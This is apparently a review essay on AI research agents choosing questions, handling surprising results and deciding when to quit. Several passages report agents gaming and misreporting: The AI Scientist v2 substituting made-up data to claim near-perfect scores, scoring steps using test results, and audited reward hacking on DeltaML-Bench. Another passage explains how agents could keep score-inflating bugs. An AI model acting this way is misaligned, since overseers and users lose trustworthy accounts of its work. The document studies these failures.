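GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's 9% of the time. Early models typically compared states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the effect of the policy from whatever led those states to adopt it. From January 2026, almost all the new models beat Snyder on design. They had begun to look for natural experiments, in which some accident or rule exposes one group to a policy but not a similar group. But the graders often found the questions behind these designs substantially less valuable than Snyder's.

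Some of this gap could come from how the papers were selected. Highly cited papers are the successes of a long career, while the models' proposals were ordinary attempts. Selecting by citations may also favor important questions more than careful designs, which would have made the comparison harder for the models on questions than on designs.

A more basic difficulty is that the human graders didn't consistently agree about the questions. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question in political science is a real target at all, or something people value because a person came up with it. The blind comparison counts somewhat against the second idea, unless graders could tell the proposals apart by their style. As for the first, graders can disagree about individual pairs and still share a general preference. Suppose each grader independently prefers Snyder's question 70% of the time,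 whichever pair is in front of them. Two graders will then agree on

$$0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$$

of the pairs, exactly as often as their separate habits predict. Snyder wins overall, although the graders have no common view of any particular pair. Labels of this kind could teach a model that questions like Snyder's are better on average, but they would give it no help in choosing among its own.

### Open conjectures in combinatorics

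Mathematics allows a different approach because experts can check whether a proof is right. According to Techno-Science, a science news site, a system called FAR starts from a field of study and searches the literature for open questions. In a combinatorics trial, it found 5,245 relevant papers among 51,110. It extracted 6,453 conjectures or possible open problems from them and kept 4,717 after checking their status.

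FAR then attempted all of them and produced 1,050 answers that it presented as new. Other AI agents accepted 598 of these, and a final filter kept the 77 it rated interesting enough for mathematicians to look at. FAR's creators examined 15 that they found particularly interesting. All 15 were correct, but somebody had already published one a few months earlier, which the automated search had missed.

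Unusually, FAR assesses how interesting a result is only after it has a proof. That works when an attempt takes little effort, but Hamming's chemists could attempt perhaps a few important problems in a career, so they had to judge in advance. The 15 correct proofs are also weak evidence of how well the filter for interest works, because people picked those 15 and there is no report of what the 521 rejected results were like.

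People had also done the earlier choosing, since every conjecture in the trial was one that a mathematician had thought worth stating in a paper. Other projects also rely on problems that people have already stated. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) notes that a model given about 4,000 open problems produced a large collection of new mathematical results. In papers on functional analysis, *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) found 42,483 passages that appear to state open problems. It gives the people who formulated a question part of the credit for any established result.

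Even finding out which questions are open takes judgment. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) used a language model to extract open conjectures from recent papers. When a stronger model rechecked 2,261 of them, it rejected 337, about 15%. The project also used a model to estimate how interesting each conjecture was, but there is no comparable check on those estimates.

The mathematician Alexander Grothendieck thought the decisive step is often to see a question nobody had seen before. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) quotes him and describes a system that forms its own conjectures from data, guided by whether it can prove them. But provability is a poor guide to interest, since endless true statements would interest no mathematician. The paper calls mathematical interest impossible to define and uses a test problem that avoids the need to measure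 it.

### Who sets the agenda in AI laboratories

As of 2026, AI companies report that people still choose their research problems, although these companies have the strongest incentive to hand that choice to agents and the best models for it. The *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how four leading companies used agents internally. According to Kanke's summary, the report found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

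OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that people set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. OpenAI sorted the agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total.

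That share is a weak measure of who is in charge because it counts text, and deciding to drop a project may take one sentence while building it takes thousands of lines of code. OpenAI's figures on supervision are more informative. In the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Anthropic describes a similar division of labor. Its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, updated in September, says that in engineering, people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. The essay describes research as deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. These tasks are closer to choosing experiments than to choosing the goal. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on a path where efficiency keeps rising while humans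 keep control of the direction.

These statements describe what companies do and are a poor guide to what the models could do. A company may keep such decisions with people because it is accountable for them, or because it doesn't trust an agent with its budget. OpenAI says the decision whether to fully automate AI research must depend on preserving human control. Still, if agents don't choose problems in daily work, the companies collect few of the examples they would want for training, in which an agent chooses a problem and then has to work with the results.

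### Consequences for emergence and for a separate signal

The evidence is mixed on whether the ability to choose problems comes automatically with other research skills. The political science results suggest it doesn't, since designs got much better in 2026 while the questions mostly lagged behind. The experiments that Kanke collected are more favorable to the idea that it does. About three in five of the experiments that the four larger models proposed were sound, valuable and new, compared with about one in five for the two smaller models.

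General ability doesn't explain the whole pattern. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed 84 experiments that went beyond the paper and weren't obvious, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 proposed 17, even though the two pairs did about equally well on soundness, value and novelty. This suggests that something in the models' training affects which experiments they propose. None of these studies had access to the training, so it is unknown whether the developers rewarded such proposals or they were a side effect.

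There is still a case for a separate signal, but the labels these studies would supply have serious faults. Model judges are cheap and already available, but they rank an unobvious experiment first less often than random choice would. An agent trained on their rankings would probably become more conventional. Scoring proposals by their agreement with later papers would have favored Llama 4 Scout, whose proposals the reviewers liked least. Human graders could correct both faults, but they would first have to agree on which questions are better.

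Running every proposal and judging the results avoids some of this. At roughly $15 for five experiments, a developer could run 5,000 for about $15,000. Kanke suggests going further and giving an agent a fixed budget to divide among its own proposals, which it could redivide after the first results. Human researchers would get the same budget for comparison. If the agent were rewarded for the value of what it found, its choice of question would affect its reward, which never happens on a scored task. Nobody would have to estimate the value of a question in advance, because the results would be rated instead. But rating results rewards luck, and the auditors in this study already preferred experiments that came out as predicted. A 45-minute limit would also exclude any question that needs longer to show promise, including the charity researcher's, which took three months to produce its first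 surprising result.

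## Choosing what to measure and noticing a surprising result

Suppose the charity researcher has 1,000 pairs of search results, and in 20 of them the two sentences contradict each other. A program that never flags a pair is right about the other 980, so its accuracy is 98%, though it finds no contradictions. A second program finds 15 of the 20 and raises 45 false alarms. Counting the 5 contradictions it misses, it makes 50 mistakes, so its accuracy is only 95%. But its recall, the share of contradictions found, is 75%, compared with 0% for the first program.

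Which program is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a contradiction than to raise a false alarm. If a miss is $c$ times as bad as a false alarm, the first program's mistakes are as bad as $20c$ false alarms and the second's are as bad as $5c+45$, so the second is better whenever $c$ is above 3. Ranking the programs by accuracy amounts to setting $c$ to 1. For advice about medicines in pregnancy, $c$ is surely much higher. The researcher knows this from thinking about the charity's visitors, and could not learn it from any amount of training on the 1,000 labeled pairs.

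A badly chosen measure can hide a discovery as well as favor the wrong method. If she tracked only accuracy, the second program would look slightly worse, and she would probably drop it without noticing its large gain in recall, which would need explaining.

### How two research systems chose data and metrics

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how two open-source automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, make these choices. Both systems take a task description and produce a finished paper. The task was to learn a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", that accepts or rejects strings of colored shapes. Luo and colleagues invented the task so that no model could have seen it in training.

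In the first experiment, each system had to pick 4 of 20 datasets to test its method on. The datasets had meaningless names and appeared in a new random order each time, with the best earlier score on each. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its picks from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the earlier scores were hidden. The easiest datasets also had the highest earlier scores to beat, so favoring them wasn't clearly an attempt to look good. But neither system seems to have picked datasets based on how well they would test its method.

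The second experiment offered two equally defensible metrics, one giving more weight to strings with many different shapes and the other to strings with many different colors. Luo and colleagues corrupted some test labels so that one metric would look worse than the other, which gave a dishonest system a reason to report only the better one. When the instructions listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which it had the worse score. When the color metric came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of its 40 runs and used substitutes such as training loss. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, and the choice of metric mostly seemed arbitrary.

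In a third experiment, a system chose bad data and also failed to notice a surprising result. Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the systems, so a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score only 80% or 70%. They gave the systems this figure as the best known result. The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97% and 100% in 4 of 20 runs. In these runs it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or made-up data, and its papers sometimes left this out. A researcher who beat the best known result by 20 to 30 points would normally look for a mistake before writing the paper.

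Both systems also run several experiments and use a scoring step to decide which one to develop or report. This step has access to the test results, which researchers are supposed to set aside until the end. To find out whether it used them, Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments with the same ranking on training, validation and test data, then reversed the test scores. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen the experiment with the worst validation score, but it did so in 49% of trials once the reversal gave that experiment the best test score. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

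Choosing by test score exaggerates the result even if nobody cheats. If five methods are equally good and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.2 points too high on average. A complete reversal between validation and test scores should also have looked suspicious, but the scoring step could only pick an experiment and had no way to trigger an investigation.

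Both systems date from 2025, and The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, which is now far from the strongest model. Some of the faults are also in the surrounding software, which a developer could change to hide the test results from the scoring step. Newer models probably choose better. In the TasteVal tasks that withheld the metric, Claude Opus 5 often looked for public data resembling what it thought the hidden test contained, so it at least had a reason for choosing a dataset.

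Luo and colleagues also had a language model judge whether projects contained particular faults, in sets where half the projects did. From the paper alone it was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. When it also had the logs and code it was right 74% of the time, though it still wrongly found faults in 30% of the sound projects. A developer who wanted to train an agent to choose good measures would therefore have to base the reward on what the agent did, because the finished paper often doesn't show it.

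### Telling a real improvement from an apparent one

Each task in *DeltaML-Bench* gives the agent a paper with its code and data, and the agent must beat the published result. An audit then examines what the agent did, looking for specification gaming (also called reward hacking). Software checks whether the agent typed result numbers directly into its program, whether it saved a trained model of plausible size, and whether the training logs show enough steps and a falling error. A language model also reads the full record of the run.

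With a standard agent program, the audit flagged 33% of Claude Sonnet 4's six-hour runs and 48% of its twelve-hour runs. For GPT-5, the figures were 11% and 9%. With a second program, which explores many solutions and can return to earlier ones, the audit flagged no runs. The benchmark's creators don't know which feature of the second program made the difference, and they haven't estimated how often the audit misses gaming or flags an honest run. The second program's runs may therefore include some gaming that the audit missed.

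The audit mainly checks whether the agent trained a model and reported its real score. A researcher also wants to know whether the gain would survive a second attempt. The benchmark counts a run as successful if it beats the published figure by any amount. Suppose an agent's changes do nothing, and repeated training runs fall above or below the published figure equally often. One run then has a 50% chance of success, and the best of five has a chance of

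$$1-0.5^5\approx 0.97.$$

Most of the published results were evidently harder to beat than this, since even GPT-5 with the better program and twelve hours succeeded in only 49% of runs. But a small gain could be due to luck even if the training log is accurate.

### What biologists did with unexpected results

Noticing a surprising result helps little unless the researcher responds to it sensibly. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn describe earlier research in which some famous scientists made important discoveries by attending to surprising results. They also cite work showing that scientists respond to anomalies in many ways, from changing their theory to ignoring the result.

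In *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar describes spending a year in leading molecular biology laboratories and recording their weekly meetings to see what scientists do during a project. Interviews afterward weren't enough, because scientists often couldn't remember how an idea had developed.

Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, report on 12 of these meetings at three very successful laboratories. The scientists discussed 417 results, and 223 of them (53%) contradicted what they had predicted.

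The scientists first blamed the method for 196 of the 223 surprises, suspecting, for example, that they had kept a sample at the wrong temperature. For the other 27, they considered a theoretical explanation. They followed up 154 of the surprises, using the same method, a modified one, or similar control conditions. The unexpected result appeared again in 84 cases. They then gave a theoretical explanation for 51 of these 84 (61%), compared with 12% of all the surprises at first.

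The scientists had reason to blame the method first, though doing so might look like a reluctance to accept bad news. In interviews, they said they knew how often methods go wrong, and nearly half of the surprises they followed up didn't reappear. The counts record which explanations the scientists offered, so they don't show how often those explanations were right. They do show a reasonable pattern, in which scientists check a surprising result, and it can change a theory if it holds up.

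The scientists were less careful about results they had predicted. They usually went straight on to the next planned experiment, though a wrong temperature can also produce an expected result.

Repeating a biological experiment with fresh samples can reveal a mistake in the first attempt, but an agent that reruns a faulty machine-learning program repeats the fault. Changing the random seed only shows how much the score varies by chance. To find a bug, the agent has to test the result in a different way, for example by rewriting the evaluation from scratch or by trying a method that ought to fail, such as the charity researcher's crude script that looked only for words like "no" and "not".

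### When the surprise is a high score

Dunbar's biologists investigated results that contradicted their expectations. An agent rewarded for its score has a reason to investigate disappointing results. Unexpected results are often disappointing, but an unexpectedly high score is not, so the agent lacks that reason to investigate it.

Suppose each version of an agent's program has a 10% chance of containing an error that lowers its official score by 5 points and a 10% chance of one that raises it by 5 points. An error of the second kind might let the program exploit something in the test data that has nothing to do with the problem. A researcher who checks every surprise will find both kinds. An agent trained on the score learns to hunt for the first kind and keep the second. If it tries 20 versions, the probability that at least one contains an error in its favor is

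$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88.$$

If the versions otherwise differ by only a point or two, the agent will nearly always submit one with an error that inflates its score. Each score accurately reports what the scoring script computed, but the agent has learned to look only for errors that lower scores.

Hidden tests remove this incentive only for faults in the agent's own validation code. Faults in the official data or scoring script can still raise its reward. Developers can find and repair some of these, but to catch the rest they would have to anticipate faults that a good researcher would discover during the work. Penalizing known exploits trains the agent to avoid them, but may do little to make it suspicious of a new one.

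### Three readings of a negative result

Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, discuss research projects that a person directs in plain language while agents carry out most of the steps. They point out that a negative result can mean that the method is flawed, that the evaluation is wrong, or that the researcher has found something interesting. In their view, the human should decide which explanation is right, because the decision requires knowledge of the field that careful instructions cannot replace.

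The charity researcher had such a result when the gains from her training method mostly vanished on sentences outside SICK. The method may have taught the model nothing general about contradiction. Or the people who labeled the outside sentences may have used a stricter definition of contradiction, which would make her test unfair to the method. A third possibility is that the method worked as intended, but the contradictions in SICK depend so heavily on the word "not" that the model had little else to learn from them. That finding about the dataset would probably be more useful to other researchers than the method.

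All three explanations predict the same low score, so she needs more experiments to tell them apart. She could test the second explanation by relabeling a hundred of the outside sentences using the SICK definition. To test the third, she could train on SICK contradictions that contain no negative word. If performance outside SICK then improved, that explanation would become more likely. An agent working only for a higher score would have a reason to run the training experiment, since it might lead to a better model, but not to relabel the sentences, because the new labels wouldn't change the official score.

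A negative result can also mean that the test was too small. Suppose a method really raises accuracy from 70% to 75%, and she compares it with the old one on 100 separate sentences each. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30}{100}+\frac{0.75\times0.25}{100}}\approx 0.063,$$

which is larger than the improvement itself. She would get a statistically significant difference only about one time in eight. The instructions that Kanke gave to the reviewing models allow for this, since a null result counts against a claimed effect only if it rules out an effect large enough to matter.

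Feng and Liu's article is a perspective piece and does not test whether agents can make these distinctions. Benchmarks offer some indirect evidence that agents find interpretation hard. *EXP-Bench* (2025) used a language model to classify the failures of agents that ran machine-learning experiments. Wrong interpretations of the results had a prevalence of 20%, and missing content in the conclusions 26%. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), agents try to rediscover published findings, and one type of error is running the right experiments but failing to notice a trend in the data.

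Another approach is to make the agent state its expectations. The instructions in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) require an agent to write down a falsifiable hypothesis before it has results, and later to name at least one alternative explanation for what it found. This is sensible, because an agent that records no expectation can describe any outcome as what it expected. But an agent could satisfy the second requirement by mentioning random variation every time, even when a good researcher would worry about a different explanation.

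### Surprise as a reward

If scored tasks give agents little reason to pursue surprises, a developer could reward surprise itself. One way to measure it is Bayesian surprise, which is the distance between what an observer believes after seeing the evidence and what it believed before. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{after}}\,\|\,P_{\text{before}})=\sum_h P_{\text{after}}(h)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{after}}(h)}{P_{\text{before}}(h)}$$

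The sum runs over the possible answers $h$, which here are that a hypothesis is true and that it is false. Suppose the charity researcher is 90% sure that her contradiction model relies on the meaning of the sentences. After seeing her crude script do almost as well, she is only 30% sure. Her surprise is

$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.9}+0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.1}\approx -0.33+1.36=1.03$$

nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the script had failed as she expected and her confidence had risen from 90% to 97%, the surprise would have been only 0.04 nats.

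This reward has an attractive property. Suppose an observer thinks a hypothesis has probability $p$ of being true, is right about that probability, and can run an experiment that will settle the question. The surprise it can expect is

$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is 0.69 nats for a toss-up and 0.20 nats when $p$ is 0.95. A reward for accurate forecasts, such as a low Brier score, has the opposite effect.

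*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) is a project from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It used Bayesian surprise to guide an agent that gets a dataset but no research question. The agent proposes a hypothesis about the data, writes a program to test it, and uses the result to propose further hypotheses.

To measure belief, the system asks a language model several times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the experimental result and then with it. It represents the belief as a Beta distribution, which spreads weight over all the probabilities from 0 to 1. If the model answers yes $k_0$ times out of $n$ before the experiment and $k_1$ times out of $n$ afterward, the average belief goes from

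$$\frac{1+k_0}{2+n}\qquad\text{to}\qquad\frac{1+k_0+k_1}{2+2n}.$$

The search gets a reward of 1 if this average crosses 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The rule is strict because the second average also includes the earlier answers. If the model says yes 9 times out of 10 before seeing the result and 3 times out of 10 afterward, the average falls only from 0.83 to 0.59 and the reward is 0. For the search to earn the reward, the model would have to say yes at most once after seeing the result.

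The hypotheses form a tree in which each new one builds on earlier experiments. At each step the search favors branches that have produced many surprises, with a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. Agarwal and colleagues tested this search with GPT-4o on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, allowing 500 hypotheses per dataset. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods and did best on 17 of the 21.

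Agarwal and colleagues also had people with advanced science degrees rate hypotheses found using four rewards. The other three came from asking the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
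| Model says it is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Bayesian surprise, which measures the change in a model's belief, was by far the best way to find results that surprised people. It is encouraging that this measure predicts human surprise so much better than the model's own ratings of surprise do. But raters didn't find these results any more interesting or useful than the others. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that people's ideas of interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. The ratings also fit a simpler explanation, that a result can surprise people without being worth knowing.

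### Bugs and noise also change beliefs

A faulty experiment can change a model's mind as effectively as a discovery. Agarwal and colleagues had two people check 175 experiments from one dataset, and about 98% correctly carried out the plan. This is a good rate, but the mistakes are likely to be much more common among the surprises. Suppose 2% of experiments contain a bug, and a bug overturns the model's belief half the time, while a sound experiment does so 5% of the time. The share of surprises caused by bugs is then

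$$\frac{0.02\times0.5}{0.02\times0.5+0.98\times0.05}\approx 17\%.$$

The search would also spend more of its budget on the branches where these bugs occurred, since they look promising.

Noise causes similar trouble. In the surprises the system found, the model more often stopped believing a hypothesis than started believing one. Many of the surprises were therefore negative results, which are ambiguous. If a dataset is too small to show a real effect, the test will come out negative, and the model may abandon a correct belief.

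A careful observer can guard against this by allowing for faulty experiments. Suppose an observer believes a hypothesis with probability 0.9, and a working experiment gives the right answer 95% of the time. After a negative result, an observer who trusts the experiment completely should lower its belief to 0.32, a surprise of 0.97 nats. An observer who thinks that 30% of experiments are broken, and that broken ones give either answer equally often, should lower its belief only to 0.67, a surprise of 0.19 nats. The second observer resembles Dunbar's biologists, who suspected the method first, but if a developer used surprise as a training reward, the first observer would receive about five times as much.

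The model could also learn to misreport its beliefs, for example by reporting high confidence in a claim it doubts and then lowering it. Agarwal and colleagues avoid both problems by using the reward only to direct the search, not to update the model's weights. A developer who wanted to train on the reward could take the beliefs from a separate, frozen model, though the agent might still learn to produce experiments that mislead that model.

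A better safeguard would be to give the reward only after a second agent reproduces the result from a description of the experiment, without seeing the first agent's code. This copies how the biologists followed up a surprise. It would catch many bugs and some chance results, but it would increase the cost, and any fault in the data would still affect both agents. With this check, a surprise reward could credit the charity researcher for pursuing the success of her crude script, but it would give the same credit for an equally surprising fact about a dataset that nobody uses.

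## Deciding when to abandon a direction

The charity researcher has spent eight weeks on a training method whose gains mostly vanish outside SICK. She could quit too early, when another two weeks would have made the method work, or persist too long, when a different project would be a better use of her time.

Persisting too long with a method is easier for a researcher to recognize afterward than quitting too early, because she can count the weeks she wasted. If she quits too early, she will probably never find out unless somebody else makes the method work. Anyone who collects training examples from finished projects has the same difficulty, since the records don't show what a dropped method would have achieved.

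### When to stop

She should continue as long as the next stretch of effort is worth more, on average, than the best other use of the same time. Suppose the method works with probability $p$, success is worth $V$, and she needs $t$ more weeks to find out. If her best alternative produces value at a rate of $a$ per week, she should continue while

$$\frac{pV}{t} > a.$$

Say success is worth 10, she needs two more weeks, and studying how people wrote the contradictions in SICK would be worth 1 per week. The two options are worth the same when $p$ is 0.2. At $p=0.4$ the method is worth 2 per week, so she should stay with it. At $p=0.1$ it is worth 0.5 per week, so she should switch.

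The rule leaves out the eight weeks she has already spent, which matter only for what she learned about $p$ and perhaps for code that shortens $t$. The decision depends as much on the alternative as on the method, so a researcher should persist with a poor idea if she has no better one and drop directions readily if she has many good ones. The value of the next two weeks also has to include anything they make possible later, or she would never start a project that takes months to produce a result.

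### People and models that persist too long

Psychologists have studied persistence mostly through investment decisions. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students play a financial executive. Some first gave $10 million in research funds to one of a company's two divisions, and others were told that a predecessor had made this choice. All then learned whether the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students put the most money into the original division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly, a pattern Staw called escalating commitment.

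The effect reported in this famous experiment is hard to reproduce. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, repeated the condition expected to produce the strongest escalation and observed none. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists two later attempts, one with mixed results and one that failed. In the failed attempt, 365 participants simply invested more in the more promising projects.

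Investing more after a loss isn't always a mistake either. Staw (1981) pointed out in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* that people can often recover from a setback by committing more to the same course. Under the stopping rule, the decision depends on whether the division's prospects justify the new money.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave a version of the task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. After a bad result, the model gave the original division slightly less money if it had chosen the division itself (an average of $4.65 million out of $20 million) than if a predecessor had ($5.18 million). But when two copies discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised.

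In another version, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, and it gave that division 69% of the money on average. The executive also owned stock options tied to the division, so this version doesn't isolate the effect of past commitment. The result for equal partners is more relevant to research agents, which often work in teams. However, one older model's business decisions are weak evidence about how a team would handle a failing experiment.

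### Ideas dropped on weak evidence

Early results are rarely as clear as in the 40-GPU-hour example, and an agent that trusts them too much will abandon a direction too early.

Suppose a method really improves the average score by $d=0.3$ standard deviations, or 0.3 times the typical spread between individual cases. The agent compares $n$ cases with the method to $n$ cases without it, using a test at the 5% level, which reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none. The test's power, meaning the probability that it detects the real effect, is about

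$$\Phi\!\left(d\sqrt{n/2}-1.96\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With 20 cases per group, the power is about 16%. An agent that drops the idea after a null result will therefore discard a true effect about 84% of the time. It needs about 175 cases per group to raise the power to 80%.

A null result from the small test should hardly change the charity researcher's mind. If she starts out 40% sure that her method has an effect of this size, and otherwise thinks it has none, her belief afterward should be

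$$\frac{0.4\times0.84}{0.4\times0.84+0.6\times0.95}\approx 0.37.$$

Her belief is still well above 0.2, the level at which she should switch, and it would take about eight such results in a row to lower it that far. After a null result with 175 cases per group, her belief should fall to 0.12, and she should stop.

Weak tests do the most harm to an agent that tries several ideas. Suppose it has six correct ideas and tests each on 20 cases per group. Each test has an 84% chance of rejecting a correct idea, so the probability that the agent rejects all six is $0.84^6\approx 35\%$. It might then conclude that the problem has no solution.

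Small tests can still be a sensible way to search when an agent has many ideas. Suppose the agent can run 350 cases and a fifth of its ideas are right. If it uses all the cases on one idea, it has a 16% chance of detecting a real effect. If it divides them among eight small tests of different ideas, its chance is about 23%, although about two in five of its positive results would be false alarms that it would have to weed out by repeating those tests. This strategy depends on the later ideas being as good as the first, because an agent that starts with its best idea and drops each one after a weak test will end up working on its worst.

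### Two research projects in six days

Kirgis and colleagues observed this pattern when they gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Human researchers had already answered the questions, but the agents could not look up the findings. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' write-ups as if reviewing them for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

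For one question, the agent had to find out whether a developer can split a language model's persona, the stable character it shows in its answers, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other question was about TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data such as medical records. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that detects this drop without access to the correct answers and relies on something specific to this type of model.

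Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source program. It had six days (five plus a one-day extension), $3,000 of API credit for running the model, additional credit for GPUs, and web access. It could start sub-agents and send drafts to AI reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering apart from one bug in OpenClaw. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed GPU servers. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early approaches, but they scored the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

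The persona agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It tried the first, saw some basic positive results, and stopped exploring after 5 hours without testing the other two. It had hoped to show that a trained trait affects behavior the agent had not trained for, but gave this up after one early test found no effect. It then repeated the negative finding on several larger models. The agent dropped its ambitious claim on much less evidence than it later collected to support the modest one.

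The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. With more than a hundred hours left, it decided to argue that no alarm of the required kind could beat existing methods. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a huge leap from a few failed attempts, but he also wrote that in his experience the signals the agent had tried don't work. The agent may have been right to drop each of its six approaches, and its mistake was to conclude that there was nothing else to try.

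Both agents relied on small hand-made datasets or artificially altered data. Their AI reviewers noticed this and many of the other faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents' own review process never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but neither agent started again. Instead, they added caveats and narrowed their claims. David Africa, a co-author of the persona paper, said that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

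In each run, the agent made both mistakes, quitting its ambitious ideas too early and persisting too long with the paper that remained. The second mistake is clearer in light of the unused budget, since both runs ended with less than half of the API credit spent and the rest had no other use. Under the stopping rule, $a$ was therefore close to zero, so retesting a dropped idea on more data was worthwhile if it had any real chance of success. The persona agent did use its extra day for a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed.

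### A second model, and the limits of the evidence

OpenClaw might have limited the agents' performance, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program. The agent again ran experiments that were too small, contributed nothing new and reported a negative finding. It did find a dataset with a real change over time or place, whereas the first agent had mostly made its own changes to the data.

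It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying one hypothesis after another, and began a larger test of a promising one only when little credit remained. It needed to stop looking for new ideas sooner.

Two questions and three main runs are a small sample. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Several core members of the team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team published the reviews and most of the logs so others can check its interpretation. Nobody gave human researchers the same six days, so it is unclear how many of them would have changed course in time.

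The design also required agents to submit a paper even if they correctly judged the question hopeless, in which case a paper on negative results was the natural choice. The study can therefore show whether agents abandon a method, but not whether they would abandon a question.

The team's members disagree about what went wrong. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* mentions two explanations, a lack of creativity and "epistemic lock-in", meaning that the agents could no longer use feedback productively. An agent that has better ideas but ignores them needs to learn when to quit. But if an agent can't think of a better idea, it is following the stopping rule when it stays with a bad one, and training it to quit more readily would leave it with nothing to do. One could test which explanation applies by giving an agent several good alternatives when its reviews turn bad and seeing whether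 it takes one.

The evidence so far is mixed. The persona agent had two untested methods on its own list, which suggests lock-in. The TabPFN agent had tried every method on its list, which looks more like a shortage of ideas.

### Requiring agents to keep going

If agents drop ideas too early, a developer could forbid them from doing so. Du and Chung (2026, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*) did this in Station, a simulated research community in which six agents choose their own directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. The agents used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A run lasts 300 ticks, and in each tick every agent receives one update and gives one response.

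One agent acts as the Supervisor. Each of the others sends it a research proposal and promises to work on that direction for at least 60 ticks. If an agent reports negative results, bugs or failure and wants to change direction before then, the Supervisor is instructed to refuse unless the work has become impossible. It tells the agent to investigate further or try another implementation, and may not suggest directions of its own.

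Every 50 ticks, each agent must also review its work as an outside expert would. GPT-5.5 writes the review, whatever model the agent normally uses. One of the review prompts is for checking whether the agent is jumping to new directions after a few failures it doesn't understand, or is stuck on a futile method. The agent then writes itself a policy for when to change direction.

Du and Chung tested Station, without internet access, on the questions behind three published papers. They divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts and counted how many the agents rediscovered with supporting evidence. They compared Station with two other systems, AI Scientist-v2 and Codex Multiagent-v2, and gave each at least as much experiment time as Station. The table shows the average percentage of findings recovered.

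| System | Planning in a game-playing network | Structure in language-model outputs | Memory in recurrent networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station, 300 ticks | 75.8 | 70.4 | 41.9 | 62.7 |
| Station, first 100 ticks | 72.4 | 70.4 | 40.7 | 61.2 |
| Station without Supervisor or reviews | 57.9 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| AI Scientist-v2 (three models) | 6.1–19.2 | 32.4–37.0 | 0.0–11.1 | 14.4–20.6 |
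| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 6.1 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 15.4 |

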